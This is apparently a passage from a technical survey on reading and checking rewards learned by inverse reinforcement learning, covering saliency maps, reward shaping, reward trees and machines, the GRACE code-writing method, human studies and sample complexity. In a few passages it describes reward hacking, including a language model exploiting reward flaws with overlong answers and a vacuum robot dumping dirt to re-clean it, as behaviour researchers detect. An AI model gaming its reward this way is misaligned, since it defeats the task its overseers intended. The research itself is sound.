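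The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature, because a weight is a number of points per unit. If a driver loses 1 point per minute and 0.5 points per mile, the two weights look comparable. If distance is measured in metres instead, the same preference has a weight of about −0.0003, and the driver seems not to care about distance. Multiplying each weight by the value of its feature, as He and colleagues do for their analysts, gives a number of points that doesn't depend on the unit.

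Correlated features make learned weights hard to interpret, and changing the units doesn't help. If two features always have the same value in the demonstrations, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of −1 and −1 fit exactly as well as 0 and −2, or 3 and −5, where the 3 would suggest that the expert likes something they may well dislike. He and colleagues penalise the square of each weight, which would pick −1 and −1, but the even split would come from the penalty rather than from the fraudsters' behaviour.

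The penalty also affects what a weight of zero means. Setting the derivative of He and colleagues' objective to zero shows that a weight stops moving when

weight = (fraudsters' average for the feature − generated payments' average) / λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty, unless the weight has already hit a cap that they impose. A feature therefore gets no weight if the policy that generates fake fraud already matches the fraudsters' average without encouragement. He and colleagues build part of that policy's menu of possible payments from the fraudsters' own recorded habits. So a habit that nearly all fraudsters share could end up with almost no weight, and an analyst might conclude that they don't care about it.

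*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives an example in which correlated features are dangerous. In the recordings, a driver always stops for people crossing the road with dogs, and no dog crosses alone. The data fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. A car that learns the wrong reward may not stop for a stray dog.

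They propose asking for an explanation of the reward in a situation that the recordings contain, such as a person crossing with dogs. The explanation lists how much each feature influences the score. If the figure for dogs is low, a human tester can infer that the car might ignore a dog on its own, even though nobody has recorded that case. The tester then compares explanations from other rewards that fit the data and picks the one with the best reasoning, and the algorithm uses that choice to update its estimate of the reward. This is one of the few methods designed specifically to find errors before training. It requires features with names like "dog" and a tester who knows which of them should matter.

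### A reward that depended on the score display

Images have no such named features. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied what neural networks compute when they learn a reward from images. They used regression instead of IRL, training the network to predict the true reward for each transition in recordings of an expert policy. This is much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour, so the results should be better than those from IRL.

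In their first experiment, an agent moved around a small grid, which the network received as an 11-by-11-pixel greyscale image. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the reward was 1 when the agent covered the block. The network's inputs were the images before and after each move. The environment's own code uses both, since the earlier image shows where the goal is and the later one shows whether the agent is on top of it.

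Michaud and colleagues computed a saliency map, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The output was sensitive almost entirely to the later image, so it could not depend on whether the agent now stood where the goal had been. They guessed that the network used a cruder rule, returning 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not. Both rules give the same answers in the recordings, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

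They tested the guess with images they made by hand. When the image contained no goals, the network returned nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When it contained two goals, one of which the agent had just covered, the network returned nearly 0. When it contained many goals, the network returned a large negative number. The network had in effect learned to penalise visible goals.

Michaud and colleagues then trained new policies in a grid with a goal in each corner. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise, whereas the true values were 1 and 0. The policies still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because covering a goal scored higher than not covering one. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail in a grid containing an object that deletes all the goals when touched,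 because the agent would go straight to that object.

They also trained rewards for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. This time they blurred one patch of the screen after another and recorded how much the output changed. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, blurring the ball changed the output most. In Seaquest, blurring the score display had the largest effect. Seaquest updates the displayed score when it gives the reward, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. In Breakout, the display updates one step after the reward, so the network couldn't use it this way.

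When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the learned reward for Breakout behaved as before, but the one for Seaquest became very noisy. They then trained policies on each reward and evaluated those policies by the true score.

| Game | Return after training on true reward | Return after training on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
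| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Michaud and colleagues call the return of 540 in the last row "somewhat comparable" to the 712 from training on the learned reward with the score shown. The 58% is more surprising, because the reward that had lost its main input did better, relative to the true reward, than the Breakout reward that responded to the ball. The exact percentages probably deserve little weight, because policies trained on the true reward also lost 28% of their return in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest when the display was hidden, even though hiding it does not change the true reward. Either those policies had been using the display or results vary a lot between training runs.

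A saliency map shows which inputs affect the reward, but these can differ from the inputs that affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes all the outputs without changing behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly but lead the agent to a different state. The maps therefore produce many false alarms, and Michaud and colleagues warn that they can also miss real problems. The method that worked in the grid combined a map, a guess and a hand-made test of that guess, and it needed a person who could think of the right test.

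### Simplifying, approximating and contrasting

Another approach is to replace the reward with a simpler model that is easier to read. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, in 2019 work described by Michaud and colleagues, fitted decision trees to a given reward. They then ranked the features by importance, both across all states and in individual states, and proposed trusting the explanation if the two rankings agree. Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward may have faults that the simplified model does not reproduce. This objection is serious because an agent in training searches for whatever scores highest. If the tree matches the reward network in 99% of states but misses absurdly high rewards in the other 1%, the agent will tend to end up in that 1%.

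Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, avoided this problem by considering only rewards that are equivalent to the original. They search over potential functions Φ for the one that minimises

average of J( R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) )

where J measures how hard the result is to read. One choice of J is the absolute value, which favours rewards that are zero nearly everywhere. Another version of the method penalises changes in reward from one step to the next, to give a smooth curve. The search treats the reward as a black box, so it works for any kind of network.

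In the two-state world, with all four button presses counted equally, the total absolute reward is 2 for the true reward and 1.8 for the version shaped by the value function. The smallest possible total is about 0.95, when the reward is −0.47 for staying in L, +0.47 for staying in R and 0 for switching. The search reaches this reward from any of the shaped versions. This version is clearly easier to read, since it shows that R is the better state. But the simplest reward is not the true one, which has no penalty for staying in L, and no amount of data could have shown which was right.

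In Jenner and Gleave's experiments, the method worked well on rewards they had obscured on purpose. They took a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal, added shaping based on the distance to the goal or on random numbers, and recovered something close to the original reward. When they applied the method to rewards learned from comparisons between behaviours, the results were still noisy, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned from demonstrations with the adversarial method AIRL differed even more from the true reward, and no potential function could remove the difference.

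This is the most informative result for IRL in this area because it separates the possible causes of opacity. The grid was small enough to plot every transition, so the network's internals did not make the reward hard to read. The search had also removed as much shaping as it could. Jenner and Gleave think what remained was probably error. Some learned rewards are hard to read because they are wrong, and a tool that made them look simpler would hide their errors. The experiment covered only two simple tasks and one IRL algorithm, so it does not show how often this happens.

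*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) also studies a reward learned with AIRL. The reward was learned from 1,000 expert trajectories in a grid world where an agent has to rescue seven people from a burning building. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. In a driving task, for example, if a car averages 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer might guess that the reward penalises swerving. A search algorithm looks for informative pairs, preferring short, similar trajectories with very different average rewards.

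Wehner and colleagues tested how much the pairs reveal by training a second neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a person. The network predicted the rewards of new trajectories from 46 hand-made features. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Training on random pairs gave much worse predictions, so the search was useful. But 800 explanations are far more than any person would look through, and no people took part. Wehner and colleagues also found that the reward itself was noisy and gave different scores to situations that looked alike, much as Jenner and Gleave had found.

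A person can also check a reward without reading it, by comparing its ranking of trajectories with their own. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how well the two rankings agree. This check may well catch errors that someone reading the reward would miss, but only in the kinds of trajectory included in the comparison.

### Features inside language-model rewards

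Most recent work on interpreting learned rewards concerns language models. Developers commonly train these models using a reward model, a network fitted to people's comparisons between responses. Researchers study the reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to safety. Both papers study rewards learned from comparisons, so their findings don't apply directly to rewards learned from demonstrations.

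Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closer, because they apply the tool to a reward recovered by IRL. They wanted to identify the objective a language model had learned in training, without access to the reward model used to train it. They showed a new network several responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and the rest from the model before training, and taught it to pick out the trained model's response. The network learns to give each response a score that equals, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, the logarithm of the factor by which training changed that response's probability.

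The final step from the network's internal activity to its score is linear, so splitting the activity into features also splits the score:

reward ≈ constant + Σ ωᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is what it adds to the score per unit. Beigi and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.89 between the recovered rewards and the ones that had shaped the models. They also looked for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward, for example by writing at great length. The features they found picked out hacked responses with a precision above 90%.

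These figures are much better than any reported for AIRL rewards on grids, but the problem is also easier in one respect. Beigi and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action with nothing after it, so potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which leaves the network as the main source of opacity. To identify the hacking features, they also need a set of responses that people already know are hacks, and they flag features that contribute unusually much to those responses. This is a good way to trace a known fault, but it is less clear that someone reading the list of features would discover an unsuspected one.

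*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of rewards learned from feedback a key limitation and suggests using IRL to probe them. IRL can only help if people can read the rewards it recovers.

### What people take from an explanation

Few researchers have tested reward explanations on people. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah listed reasons why showing someone a linear reward might not be enough. There may be too many features to keep in mind, the features may mean nothing to the person, or the person may understand all the weights but be unable to turn them into a plan. For complicated rewards, they expected people to learn more from demonstrations of a robot's behaviour than from features and weights.

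*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that, as expected, rewards with more features took more mental effort and were harder to understand. But giving people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity tested, although the full information took more effort to absorb. Grouping features into broader concepts worked next best, and people found it less tiring when the reward was complicated.

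Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) studied grouping more closely in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They used a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Instead of the individual rewards, the 51 participants saw a coloured map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, and others grouped them in ways that had little to do with reward, such as by column. The researchers calculated each map's complexity, which is how much information it keeps about the squares, and its distortion, which is the average squared error of the best reward predictions someone could make from it.

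They measured understanding in two ways. For feature ranking, participants put items in order of importance, and the score is the number of pairwise rankings shared with the true order, divided by the number of distinct rankings in the two orders combined. If the true order is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B, they share two rankings out of four, for a score of 0.5. For best demonstration, participants drew the best path they could, and the score is

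1 − (reward of best path − reward of participant's path) / (reward of best path − reward of worst path)

The analysis excluded six participants who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. Among the rest, more distortion was correlated with worse understanding. On a grid with random rewards, the correlation was −0.83 for feature ranking and −0.68 for best demonstration. On a grid where reward fell off smoothly with distance from one square, it was −0.97 and −0.63. More complex maps also took more effort, but the correlation was clear only on the random grid, at 0.53. The correlation of 0.23 on the smooth grid could easily be due to chance.

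A second study, with 47 people, used rewards that depended on colour. Distortion was again linked to poorer feature rankings, but it had no significant link to how well people could demonstrate the best behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the more complicated pictures in that study. The result fits Sanneman and Shah's worry that a person can know what is rewarded and still be unable to work out how to act on it.

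It is not very surprising that people rank things badly when the map hides the differences between them. The results for demonstrations are more interesting because giving demonstrations required planning. However, the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, the largest map had eight regions, and every explanation came from a known reward. By contrast, a person checking an IRL reward faces noise, shaping and possible error without knowing which is which.

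### Are rewards simpler than policies?

Researchers hope to read learned rewards because they expect a reward to be simpler than the behaviour it produces. Rawat and Rust quote Ng and Russell's statement that the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". Michaud and colleagues defend the idea with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to stay about as complicated as they are now while machines find ever more complicated ways to achieve them. If so, the advantage of reading the reward will grow.

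The argument is about the true reward. It is persuasive for chess, where a reward of 1 for winning takes one line to write down, while nobody can write down how a strong program plays. But the logarithm of an entropy-regularised expert's policy is also a reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, and reading it reveals nothing more than reading the policy would.

Even the true reward may be too complicated to read. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down, which is the reason for learning them. A reward can be much simpler than the best policy for pursuing it and still be far too complicated for a person to check.

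Some tasks that are easy to state as policies can't be stated as rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines which tasks a reward can express. In the two-state world, for example, suppose we want the agent to press the same button in both states and don't mind which. If a reward makes "always stay" and "always switch" both optimal, then each button is optimal in each state. So pressing "stay" in one state and "switch" in the other is also optimal, which is what we wanted to rule out.

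Even when a reward is short and easy to read, its consequences can be hard to foresee. Anyone can understand a vacuum robot's reward for cleaning up dirt without foreseeing that the robot will dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024) found that even experts write rewards with a particular learning algorithm in mind, so what they mean by a reward depends partly on the algorithm they expect to be trained on it.

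Rewards that are easy for people to read also tend to differ from those that help an algorithm learn. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses sparseness as a stand-in for readability and notes that rewards which speed up learning usually have to be dense. Training an agent on a dense reward and showing people its sparse equivalent may not solve this, because the two are equivalent only for an agent that finds the best policy. Jenner and Gleave caution that shaping can make that policy easier or harder to find, so an agent trained on the dense version may not behave as a reader of the sparse version would predict.

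## Rewards written as trees or programs

We can restrict the algorithm to rewards that people can follow, such as a few rules or a page of code, instead of explaining a reward after it is finished. People then read the same reward that the agent trains on, rather than a simplified copy that could leave out its faults.

### Four readable forms

A decision tree determines the reward through a series of tests. For the corridor robot, the first test might be whether the battery is below 20%. If it isn't, the reward is 0. If it is, the next test is whether the robot is in C, and the reward is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The three possible endpoints are the tree's leaves.

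A specification in temporal logic is a formula that is true or false of a whole trajectory. For example, "G ¬collision ∧ F dock" means that the robot never collides and eventually reaches the dock. A trajectory that satisfies this formula could earn a reward of 1. Engineers can write such formulas by hand or learn them from demonstrations, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reviews both approaches.

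A reward machine adds memory. It is an automaton with a fixed set of nodes, one of which is active at any time, and rules for how events move it between nodes and what reward each move gives. Suppose the corridor robot has to carry parcels from A to C. The machine starts in a node called "empty". Reaching A moves it to "carrying" and gives no reward, and reaching C from there gives a reward of 1 and moves it back to "empty". A fixed reward for each cell could not describe this task, because arriving in C should be rewarded only if the robot has been to A. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that standard learning algorithms still work if the active node counts as part of the state, because the reward then depends only on the present. Memory also helps when the agent should press the same button in both states of the two-state world, whichever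 button that is. A machine can record the first button pressed and reward each repeat.

A program can do all this and arithmetic too. For example, GRACE, which uses a language model to write rewards, produced a program that gives 100 points if the target object is directly in front of the agent and 1/(1 + d) otherwise, where d is the distance to the nearest matching object.

### What trees give up

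Researchers mostly learn reward trees from comparisons between behaviours, not from demonstrations. Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue introduced the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021). In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues measured how much performance the method loses on three simulated flying tasks, in which an aircraft had to join another jet in formation, chase it, or land using it as a reference. They learned each reward from 1,000 comparisons made by a program with access to the true reward.

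They compared an agent trained on the learned reward with one that had the true reward. The loss is how far the first agent fell short of the second, as a percentage of the gap between the second and random flying. With trees of about 20 leaves, the median loss was 12% for formation flying, 4% for chasing and 5% for landing. With neural networks it was 0%, −3% and 1%, where a negative loss means that the first agent did better.

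The tree did worst on the task with the simplest true reward, a linear function. A tree can represent a sharp threshold exactly but can only approximate a steady slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but say more experiments are needed to test this.

The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, and reading it revealed several faults. It had learned the most important rule, a heavy penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. However, the true reward favoured staying at a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the tree had no distance threshold below 43.3. It also used features that played no part in the true reward, and one of its leaves was based on a single moment in one flight. The agent trained on this tree still did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, so a test of performance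 alone would not have revealed these faults.

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) found a similar fault in a reward tree learned for CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. The true reward required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre. The learned tree had a rule for the pole but no clear rule for the cart's position. The training data came from an agent moving at random, and the pole usually fell before the cart had gone far. From the usual starting positions, an agent trained on the tree did about as well as one trained on a network.

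Their trees can also handle images, because they train like neural networks. Each question sends an input partly left and partly right, and the reward is a weighted average over all the leaves, so it no longer traces back to one path through the tree. Using only the most likely leaf restores the path but makes the reward coarser. Kalra and Brown describe a tension between rewards that train agents well and rewards that people can read. The questions can also be hard to follow. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) points out that trees trained by gradient methods combine many features in each question, and instead uses questions about one feature at a time.

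### Many machines for one behaviour

Reward machines are a good test of whether readability helps with identifiability, because algorithms can infer them from behaviour alone. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes an entropy-regularised expert that knows which node is active. The learner knows the dynamics and sees the events, but not the nodes or the rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, the machine must be in a different node after each. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories, looks for the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different nodes, and then uses ordinary IRL to infer the rewards.

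In one experiment, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. The algorithm found six machines, all identical to the true machine except for the names of their nodes. The general guarantee requires the expert's policy for histories of 256 steps (the number of cells times the square of the number of nodes), but histories of six steps were enough here.

In a less successful experiment, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success gave a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through the forbidden arrangement gave a single reward of 0.2 and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the expert acted at random, since its actions no longer affected the reward. More than 1,000 machines of up to four nodes fitted its behaviour. A machine with three nodes also fitted, because the expert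 acted the same way after success and failure, so the two could share a node. These machines are readable, but reading them would not show which was the true one.

The algorithm also needs someone to define the events, such as "in room A". In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the same researchers infer the events from data in small grid worlds. But each inferred event is only a numbered group of states, so a person still has to work out what it means.

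### How GRACE writes a reward

*GRACE* (first released in 2025, revised in January 2026), by Silvia Sapora and colleagues at Apple, is closer to ordinary IRL than most work on readable rewards because it starts from demonstrations. It needs expert trajectories and some trajectories from an agent acting at random.

A language model first reads some of the expert trajectories and writes several candidate rewards as Python functions. It can also identify the expert states that complete the task. If it does, the remaining expert states serve as negative examples along with the random states.

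Each program r then gets a score based on how well it separates expert states from negative ones:

score = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

Here D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's policy. This form comes from the adversarial method AIRL. Programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. For each parent, the language model is given the code, some states that the code scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The best programs survive. The paper lists a population of 20 programs and a run of 100 generations. That makes 2,000 revisions, which matches the average number of model calls the paper reports for each reward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

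An agent then trains briefly on the best program, and all its trajectories are added to the negative examples, which may expose new mistakes. This assumes the agent still behaves differently from the expert. The MuJoCo experiments added new trajectories ten times, while the other experiments used only the original data. If a program separates expert from negative examples well but an agent learns poorly from it, the language model is given complete expert trajectories and rewrites the program so that the reward rises steadily along them.

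### What GRACE achieved

The main test was BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table gives the trained agent's success rate. The agent receives the true reward only when it succeeds. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
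| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| PickupDist | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

These results are impressive, but GRACE and GAIL differed in their inputs as well as in the number of demonstrations. GAIL's reward was a neural network that took images of the grid as input, while GRACE's programs read an array giving the type and colour of the object in each cell. GRACE therefore did not have to learn to recognise objects, such as balls, from images.

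Agents trained on GRACE's reward also did much better on OpenDoorLoc than agents trained on the true reward. GRACE's reward can't be more correct than the true one, but its programs also reward progress, which makes learning easier. Success rates therefore partly measure how much a reward helps an agent learn.

The researchers designed the last three individual tasks in the table themselves because the language model might have seen the standard BabyAI tasks in its training data. PlaceBetween and SortColors were too hard for agents even with the true reward, so we can learn little about GRACE from them. On OpenMatchingDoor, where the agent must find a key and open the door of the same colour, GRACE reached less than half the success rate of the true reward. We would expect this result if familiarity with BabyAI had helped GRACE on the other tasks, but one task isn't enough to show that it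 did.

In MuJoCo, the rewards take as input lists of numbers describing a simulated body. On Humanoid, the most complicated body, GRACE's agents had average returns of 5,809 and 5,921 with two different language models, compared with 6,521 for GAIL and 6,512 for AIRL with 200 demonstrations, and 6,455 for training on the true reward. The paper's claim that GRACE matches or outperforms its baselines on all tasks therefore does not hold for Humanoid. The researchers suspect that language models struggle to reason about long arrays of numbers. GRACE did better on Ant, a four-legged body, with 5,707 and 6,085 compared with 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL. On the other two bodies, the differences from GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations were small relative to the variation between runs.

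### Right on the data, wrong about the task

GRACE's programs separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks, including on trajectories held back for testing. Yet some programs represented the task incorrectly. In OpenTwoDoors, they often left out the order in which the agent had to open the doors. In SortColors, they sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever it dropped them.

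The mistake about the doors arose because only the last state of each expert trajectory in BabyAI counted as a positive example, and in that state both doors are open whichever one the agent opened first. The negative examples didn't help either, probably because an agent acting at random seldom opens both doors in the wrong order. The researchers say that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors. But somebody has to notice the error first, and someone who can already describe it may not need IRL to find the reward.

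Readable code makes some errors much easier to notice. An early version of one BabyAI program gave the full reward whenever the target was no longer visible, on the assumption, stated in a comment, that the agent must have picked it up. This rule takes up two lines of the program, whereas Michaud and colleagues needed experiments to find much the same rule in their grid-world network. A later version of the program gives no reward when the target is out of view.

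But we can't tell from readable code which of several rewards the expert was pursuing. The true corridor reward and the faulty one, with its 0.8 in A, would be equally easy to read as programs. Most people would reject the faulty one because the 0.8 looks arbitrary, and a language model would probably be less likely to write it. This is a useful way to choose between them, but it relies on general knowledge about tasks rather than the robot's behavior.

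The same knowledge explains much of why GRACE needs so little data. The program it wrote for setting a timer on an Android phone, from at most 12 demonstrations, can interpret hours, minutes and seconds in an English instruction. One of the BabyAI programs treats "grey" and "gray" as the same colour. The language model supplies the kind of knowledge that a person supplied in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator by choosing the features, but nobody has to state the model's assumptions. If an expert has unusual aims, those assumptions could easily lead to the wrong reward.

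### When code becomes hard to read

The timer program is about 220 lines long, and most of it works out what is on the phone's screen. It also appears to contain a mistake. The code searches the instruction for the words "hour", "minute" and "second", and looks for the abbreviation "min" only if it finds none of them, so it would treat "1 hour 30 min" as one hour. An agent that set the timer correctly would earn less than 1 point, while one that set it for exactly an hour could earn 100. Anyone who knows Python can follow each line but could easily miss the mistake.

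GRACE's score does not penalize long programs, but the method in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) does. It evolves small programs that detect events in a physics simulation, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. A language model can then use these named events to write a reward for a goal stated in English. The named events are more meaningful to a reader than the numbered variables in GRACE's reward for Hopper, but the method has to be given the goal and does not infer it from behaviour.

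Most other work on writing rewards as code also starts from a description of the task. The best-known method is Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward and revises the code based on training results. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning. *R²E* (2026) divides this search among three specialised roles and keeps a pool of the best rewards found so far. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for both the reward and what the agent should observe. However, *GRACE* notes that Eureka needs the true reward to judge its candidates, which is what IRL tries to infer.

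Images are a more basic obstacle, because it is hard to write a rule that recognises a cat from pixels. The GRACE researchers consider neural networks better suited to this. They suggest letting programs call image recognisers, or using a small network for the hardest part of a program. The program's overall structure would be readable, but the network could still have faults like those of the image-based rewards that Michaud and colleagues studied.

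### Can people find the errors?

None of these studies of reward trees and programs tested whether people could find errors planted in a reward. The GRACE paper reports no test of how well people can read its rewards. Kalra and Brown interpreted their own trees, as did Bewley and colleagues, who also knew the true reward.

The nearest evidence comes from temporal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They saw each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

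On average, participants answered correctly 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose, which a safety check most needs to catch. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

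The specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Length had no significant effect within that range, but the study doesn't show how people would cope with 220 lines of code. Programmers may be better at finding mistakes in Python than in logic, but they probably share the tendency to look for one way a rule could work and then stop.

Training has not yet solved the problem. Hurley et al. (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, had people practise using active learning, a standard teaching method, with or without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, and neither group did significantly better than people who had no active learning. Siu and colleagues had also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on people.

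People may judge rewards better when they can also see the behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners to choose between candidate rewards, and 64% said their least favourite format was the reward function alone. Participants valued seeing which trajectories a reward favoured, along with a score for how well its ranking matched the preferred one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require people to read formulas. A person labels example behaviours as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. This can narrow down millions of formulas, but it can't separate formulas that agree with all of the person's labels.

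## How many demonstrations are needed, and when more do not help

An inferred reward can be easy to read and still be wrong because the algorithm had too little data. Sample complexity is the number of observations an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Researchers' estimates of it differ enormously, mostly because they count different things and pursue different goals.

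### Three costs and two goals

Demonstrations are usually the scarcest kind of data, since each one takes an expert's time. Interaction with the environment, in which the learner tries actions and observes the results, is easy in a simulator but could wreck a real helicopter. A learner can do without interaction if it is given the dynamics, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but Ho and Ermon's adversarial method has to run its policy in the environment throughout training. Calling an algorithm "sample-efficient" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it needs fewer demonstrations or less interaction.

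The goal matters even more. Matching the expert's performance is much less demanding than working out which rewards the expert might be pursuing.

### Matching the expert's performance

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the demonstrations for only one purpose, which is to estimate the expert's average discounted total of each of k features. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the learner comes within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the number of demonstrations m satisfies

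m ≥ [ 2k / (ε²(1−γ)²) ] × ln(2k/δ)

The first k is there because small errors in many features can add up. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed it by assuming that the reward is a weighted average of the features. The error in the value then cannot exceed the error in the worst-estimated feature, so only the k inside the logarithm remains.

Suppose a task has 64 features, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid, and γ is 0.9, so that no value exceeds 10. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, about 100,000 demonstrations are enough to lose at most 1 point of value with 95% probability. The same formula without the first k gives about 1,600. Both figures are conservative, since two minutes of driving per style was enough in Abbeel and Ng's simulator.

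Syed and Schapire's assumption also requires someone to know whether each feature is good or bad. This knowledge lets their method outperform the expert, for example by hitting fewer cars than the driver it learned from.

Neither formula depends on the number of states, so a grid with a billion cells needs no more demonstrations than a small one if 64 features describe both. But the guarantee covers only how well the learned policy performs, not whether the inferred reward is correct.

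### Estimating every reward that fits

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data it takes to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Their tasks last H steps, and the dynamics and rewards can differ from one step to the next. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. An estimate counts as accurate if every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and the other way round. For S states and A actions, they proved that some tasks require a number of queries of at least the order of

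(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.03, this comes to about 330 million, or about 68,000 once the theorem's constants are included. Metelli and colleagues also analysed a simple algorithm that queries every combination of state, action and step equally often. Its guarantee matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but in this case it holds only after about 20 billion queries, nearly 300,000 times the lower bound. With a gap this large, these results are a poor guide to how many queries a project will need. They are more useful for showing how that number grows.

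The product SA and one of the three factors of H give the number of sets of probabilities to learn, which is 8,000 here, because each action in each state at each step has its own probabilities of leading to other states. The other two factors of H arise because a mistake about where an action leads can affect the reward at every remaining step, and errors shrink only with the square root of the number of observations. This square root is also why halving ε takes four times as many queries. Setting ε = 1 is very lax, because it allows errors of half the full range of rewards. At ε = 0.1, the lower bound rises to 6.8 million. Extra confidence takes few additional queries by comparison, because δ appears only in a logarithm.

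The S inside the brackets comes from considering all rewards at once. For a single reward, we would only need to know the average value of the states that an action leads to. To get the whole set right, we need the probability of every next state, because for any error in those probabilities there is some reward that makes the error matter.

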